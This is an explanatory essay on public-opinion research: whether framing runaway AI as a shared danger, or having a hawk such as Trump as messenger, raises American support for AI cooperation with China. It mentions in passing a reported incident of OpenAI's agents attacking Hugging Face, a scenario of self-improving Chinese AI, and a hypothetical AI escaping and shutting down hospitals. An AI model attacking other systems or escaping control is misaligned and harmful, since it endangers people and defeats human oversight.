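Republican support for international cooperation on AI was much higher in a poll that named Donald Trump as the negotiator than in one that did not. But comparing two polls can't show that his name changed anyone's mind.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling uncontrolled AI a danger to both countries makes Americans more willing to work with China. In the closest experiment, from 2018, the messages warned about war rather than runaway AI and had little effect. There is better evidence, from research on arms control, that the messenger matters. Americans are less suspicious of a concession to a rival when it comes from a leader known for toughness.

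### What a poll can't show

A poll records what people think when they answer, so it may not show what changed their minds. Suppose people who have heard Bernie Sanders speak about AI are more likely than others to favor talks with China. He may have persuaded them, or they may have gone to hear him because they already agreed with him.

In a randomized survey experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets which message. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in party, age and suspicion of China, so the message is the likely cause of any later difference in their answers. For example, researchers might show a shared-threat message to 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. If 55% of the first group and 50% of the second then support talks, the message seems to have raised support by five points. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of about four points between groups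 of that size, so this result would be only just convincing.

Differences between the parties are harder to establish. If each group included 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans, chance could make the message look about 10 points more effective in one party than in the other.

These experiments also flatter the message. People read it closely, usually hear no reply from the other side, and answer within minutes.

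### Messages about AI and China

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organization that Senator Ted Cruz later questioned, ran the closest test. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains that everyone in the survey first read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

- A National Security Council official argued for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
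- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking appealed for AI that would benefit all people, in an article that also warned of a catastrophic war.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

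The articles had little effect on readers' views, except for the one quoting Musk, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. It had no clear effect on support for cooperation, so some readers apparently became warier of racing without becoming more supportive of a deal. Many people already saw no conflict between the two policies. Among those who agreed with cooperating, 29% also agreed with investing more.

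The Musk and Hawking articles warned of the same war but differed in both the speaker and the appeal, so the experiment can't show why only one of them had an effect. The people who read no article are an imperfect comparison, since they had also read about an arms race. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a sample of 2,000, or about 500 people for each version. That is too few to compare Republicans and Democrats reliably, and GovAI's results are not broken down by party. The survey took place years before most Americans had used a chatbot.

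GovAI separately asked Americans how likely the two countries were to cooperate on particular problems. The average estimate ranged from 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy to 48% for making AI act in line with human values. Americans therefore thought cooperation was slightly more likely on the problem closest to loss of control than on the others.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller experiment on 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers wanted to attack China because a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself. This group put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development within 100 years at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. They also gave higher chances of mutual inspections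 and of a ban on AI-made biological and chemical weapons. But participants were only forecasting cooperation, so the results don't show whether the scenario made them want it more.

Two later pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, did measure support for international cooperation on AI, and neither message significantly changed it. In one, which used a similar crisis, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the attack, yet the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly. Samples this small can detect only very large effects, and support was already so high that it had little room to rise.

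#### Does it matter whether the rules are international?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the terms of AI rules rather than arguments for them. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Participants chose between invented policies with randomly assigned features, so the results show how much each feature adds to a policy's appeal.

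Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety ahead of innovation. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. This is mildly encouraging for a message about keeping people in charge of weapons.

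The experiment did not vary whether China would take part, so it can't show how Americans would judge an agreement with China. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, but that result combines the seven countries, so it does not show how Republicans and Democrats compare.

#### The focus groups of summer 2026

The most recent evidence comes from focus groups, which can suggest why a message fails but cannot measure its effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these groups, in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI.

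In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect." The incident may have caused that effect, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The second script also changed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two versions.

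Engagious also found that some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China hold back. This is the usual objection to slowing down, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement rather than deciding that America had to race. The finding comes from only some of the men in a few focus groups, so it is best treated as an idea to test.

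#### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the message, the speaker and the policy separately. Some people would read that runaway AI could damage both countries' power grids, some would read that America must beat China, and the rest would read no message. The speaker might be Trump, a Democratic president or a retired general. The policy might limit only American companies, or it might also limit Chinese companies, with inspectors to check compliance.

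To measure the difference between a message's effect on Republicans and its effect on Democrats to within five points, a study would need roughly 1,500 people from each party for each of two messages, or about 6,000 in all. The study should also show people an opponent's reply, such as a warning that China would cheat, and ask for their views again some weeks later.

### Who can sell a deal with a rival?

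Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism and then visited Beijing in 1972. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that hawks, who favor toughness toward rivals, can make peace more easily than doves, who favor diplomacy.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this with experiments. In one, 1,200 American adults read in the spring of 2017 about a fictional president, Richards, who faces a dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. The experiment randomly varied his party and whether he was described as a hawk or a dove. In half the versions he withdrew troops and canceled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing.

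Conciliation was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove tried it. It raised disapproval of a dove by 35 points and of a hawk by 12, according to *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), a Good Authority article by the same two researchers. The hawk's 23-point advantage is the difference between these two increases in disapproval. When people then learned that China had responded with friendship, approval of the hawk rose, but the dove still lost support. When they learned that China had taken advantage of the gesture, both leaders lost support, and the dove lost more.

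People were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk proposed it. They also tended to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

#### Why a hawk's word counts for more

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain the advantage with a model of arms control. Each politician scores a situation as

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *M*),

where *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military and *M* is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for spending at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the two are competing for, and *g* is how much the politician values it. Hawks have a high *g*.

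Suppose both countries spend 20% on their militaries and a treaty would cut both to 10%. With invented values of *g*, the scores are:

| Politician | No treaty | Both countries cut | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*g* = 1.25) | 1.425 | 1.525 | 1.317 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.45) | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

The hawk gains from the treaty if the rival complies but loses if it cheats, so he will sign only if he expects it to comply. The dove gains even if the rival cheats, because he wants to spend less on the military anyway.

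A senator who can't judge for herself whether the rival will comply therefore learns a lot when a hawkish president proposes an agreement, and little when a dovish one does. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will comply, and knows that the president has better information, a hawk's proposal should make her nearly certain of compliance, while a dove's should leave her at 50%.

A dovish president can gain credibility when a hawkish member of Congress who knows the subject endorses a treaty. The president usually has to make concessions in return, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. Barack Obama promised billions of dollars to modernize nuclear weapons while seeking approval of New START, largely to satisfy the Republican senator Jon Kyl. Kyl voted against the treaty anyway, but enough other Republicans supported it for it to pass. Jimmy Carter nearly traded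 higher military spending for votes on a treaty with the Soviet Union, but a series of crises made the required concessions too large. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their arms treaties approved.

Voters may matter less than senators at this stage. A Pew survey just before the Senate voted on New START found that 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

The AI equivalent of a dove is someone who would limit American companies whatever China did. The Democratic senators who asked Trump for an AI agreement with Beijing also wanted stronger American safeguards without waiting for a deal, so their support is weak evidence that China would keep its promises. An endorsement from Roger Wicker or John Moolenaar, who distrust Beijing and want the United States to stay ahead, would be stronger evidence.

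A Democratic president might have to agree to more military AI funding or tighter chip controls to get such an endorsement, and the tighter controls would make Xi less willing to sign.

The model also assumes that the hawk knows whether the rival will comply, which is harder to find out with AI than with missiles. If nobody in Washington knows, a hawk who signs an agreement shows only that he is willing to risk China breaking it.

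#### Is Trump that kind of hawk?

Researchers disagreed about whether the messenger matters when Trump was preparing to meet North Korea's Kim Jong Un during his first term. Mattes and Weeks (2018) thought that Trump's threats against North Korea could protect him politically at home, as Nixon's hawkish record had protected him. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) replied the same day in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* that many Democrats would reject a deal just because it was Trump's. They added that voters might pay little attention, and that a president could be too hawkish to offer the concessions a deal requires.

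Trump's reputation on China is harder to classify. He has imposed tariffs and tightened chip controls, but he has welcomed Xi with a red carpet and praised their friendship. The hawk's advantage depends on acting out of character. A voter who sees Trump as a China hawk may conclude from his AI dialogue that talking is safe, while one who thinks he is eager for any deal with Xi will learn little from it. Several Republican senators seemed closer to the second view during Xi's visit, and most of Trump's MAGA supporters have not embraced his friendlier approach to China.

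The fictional President Richards withdrew troops, a much larger concession than the channel for warnings that Trump has agreed to. Even a dove might not lose much support over a concession that small.

Xi's reputation matters too. Good Authority reports that in a follow-up study of 1,455 people in November 2019, Americans were more likely to disapprove of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not trust his country to honor the agreement. Even an American president with the right reputation would have to explain why Beijing would comply.

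### Does a common danger bring rivals together?

The best-known evidence that a shared threat can bring rivals together comes from a summer camp. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, about 11 years old, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and kept them apart for about a week while each group grew close. Then they set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys traded insults, burned flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films did not help, and some meals ended in food fights.

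Sherif then gave the boys problems that neither group could solve alone. The staff blocked the camp's water supply and suggested that vandals might be to blame. Later, a truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start, and the two groups joined to pull it with a rope. Hostility faded over several such tasks. At the end of the tournament, fewer than one in ten of the friends the boys chose were from the other group. By the end of the camp, the share was about a quarter for the Eagles and more than a third for the Rattlers.

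Critics object that the adults created both the hostility and the conditions that reduced it. In an earlier attempt in New York State in 1953, the boys got to know one another before Sherif separated them into groups. They resisted turning on their friends and grew suspicious of the staff, and Sherif ended the study early. At Robbers Cave he had no comparison group that finished the tournament and then did nothing together, so some of the anger might have faded anyway. The boys may also have picked up what the adults expected of them.

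Even taken at face value, the study is a loose guide to AI. The boys became friendlier by solving several problems together, not by hearing a speech about a shared danger, so the study supports joint work on AI accidents more than it supports any slogan. The comparison is also weak because one country might use AI to dominate the other, and neither group of boys could have done that with a broken water tank.

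#### Newer studies

Later research suggests that the effect depends on how people understand the danger. In *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, Miao, Liu and colleagues ran three studies with 840 people, using crises such as war and air pollution. Groups became more willing to cooperate when a common threat was described as a danger to people's safety, but less willing when it was described as a danger to their resources. In *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises*, Miao, Liu and colleagues found that a common threat promoted cooperation when people thought resources were plentiful.

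An advocate who took this literally would talk about hospitals and power grids and avoid chips, electricity and jobs. Chinese leaders already complain that chips are scarce, which makes it harder to keep chips out of the discussion. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) argues that a common threat's effect on cooperation also depends on how the groups already get along.

*Public Preferences for Intergroup Assistance in Conflicts Facing Joint External Threats* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment in Israel on policies for working with Palestinians against Covid-19. People who felt more threatened by the disease were hardly more supportive of helping them or sharing costs, and political ideology mattered much more.

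Researchers have also asked whether a foreign threat, usually China, unites Americans. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide* (Myrick, 2021) found that it does not reliably do so, and that the reaction depends on domestic politics at the time. *Us And Them* (2025) found that vivid foreign threats alone did not reduce the division between the parties.

The messenger sometimes matters less than partisans might expect. In September 2023, researchers repeated a version of Myrick's experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, attributing a warning about China to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. Support for tougher policies rose in both parties whoever gave the warning, but Democrats and Republicans did not like each other any better. The warning fit both parties' existing view of China as a threat. A call to cooperate with China would not fit that view,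 and Republicans might resist it more if it came from a Democrat.

#### Climate, pandemics and AI

Research on climate change offers some hope. The political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reported in 2014 that people in the United States and 25 other countries had little enthusiasm for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on cuts by other countries. These people were more willing to punish polluters, especially those that broke a treaty.

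Support for limits on AI may depend more on what China does than support for cutting emissions does. A country that cuts emissions alone pays higher costs for a benefit that everyone shares, but it doesn't give its rival a weapon, whereas limiting AI alone could leave it behind militarily. That military risk worried the conservative men in the focus groups. A promise that binds China may make American restraint acceptable to them, so the climate results probably underestimate how much the terms of an AI deal matter.

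Covid-19 is a less hopeful comparison. The virus killed people in both countries, yet Pew found that the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China rose from 60% in 2019 to 73% in the summer of 2020. Many blamed Beijing for its handling of the outbreak. AI gives people even more reason to blame someone, because companies in both countries build it deliberately and each government hopes to gain from it. If a Chinese system escaped and shut down American hospitals, voters might conclude that the two countries urgently needed an agreement, or that China had attacked the United States.
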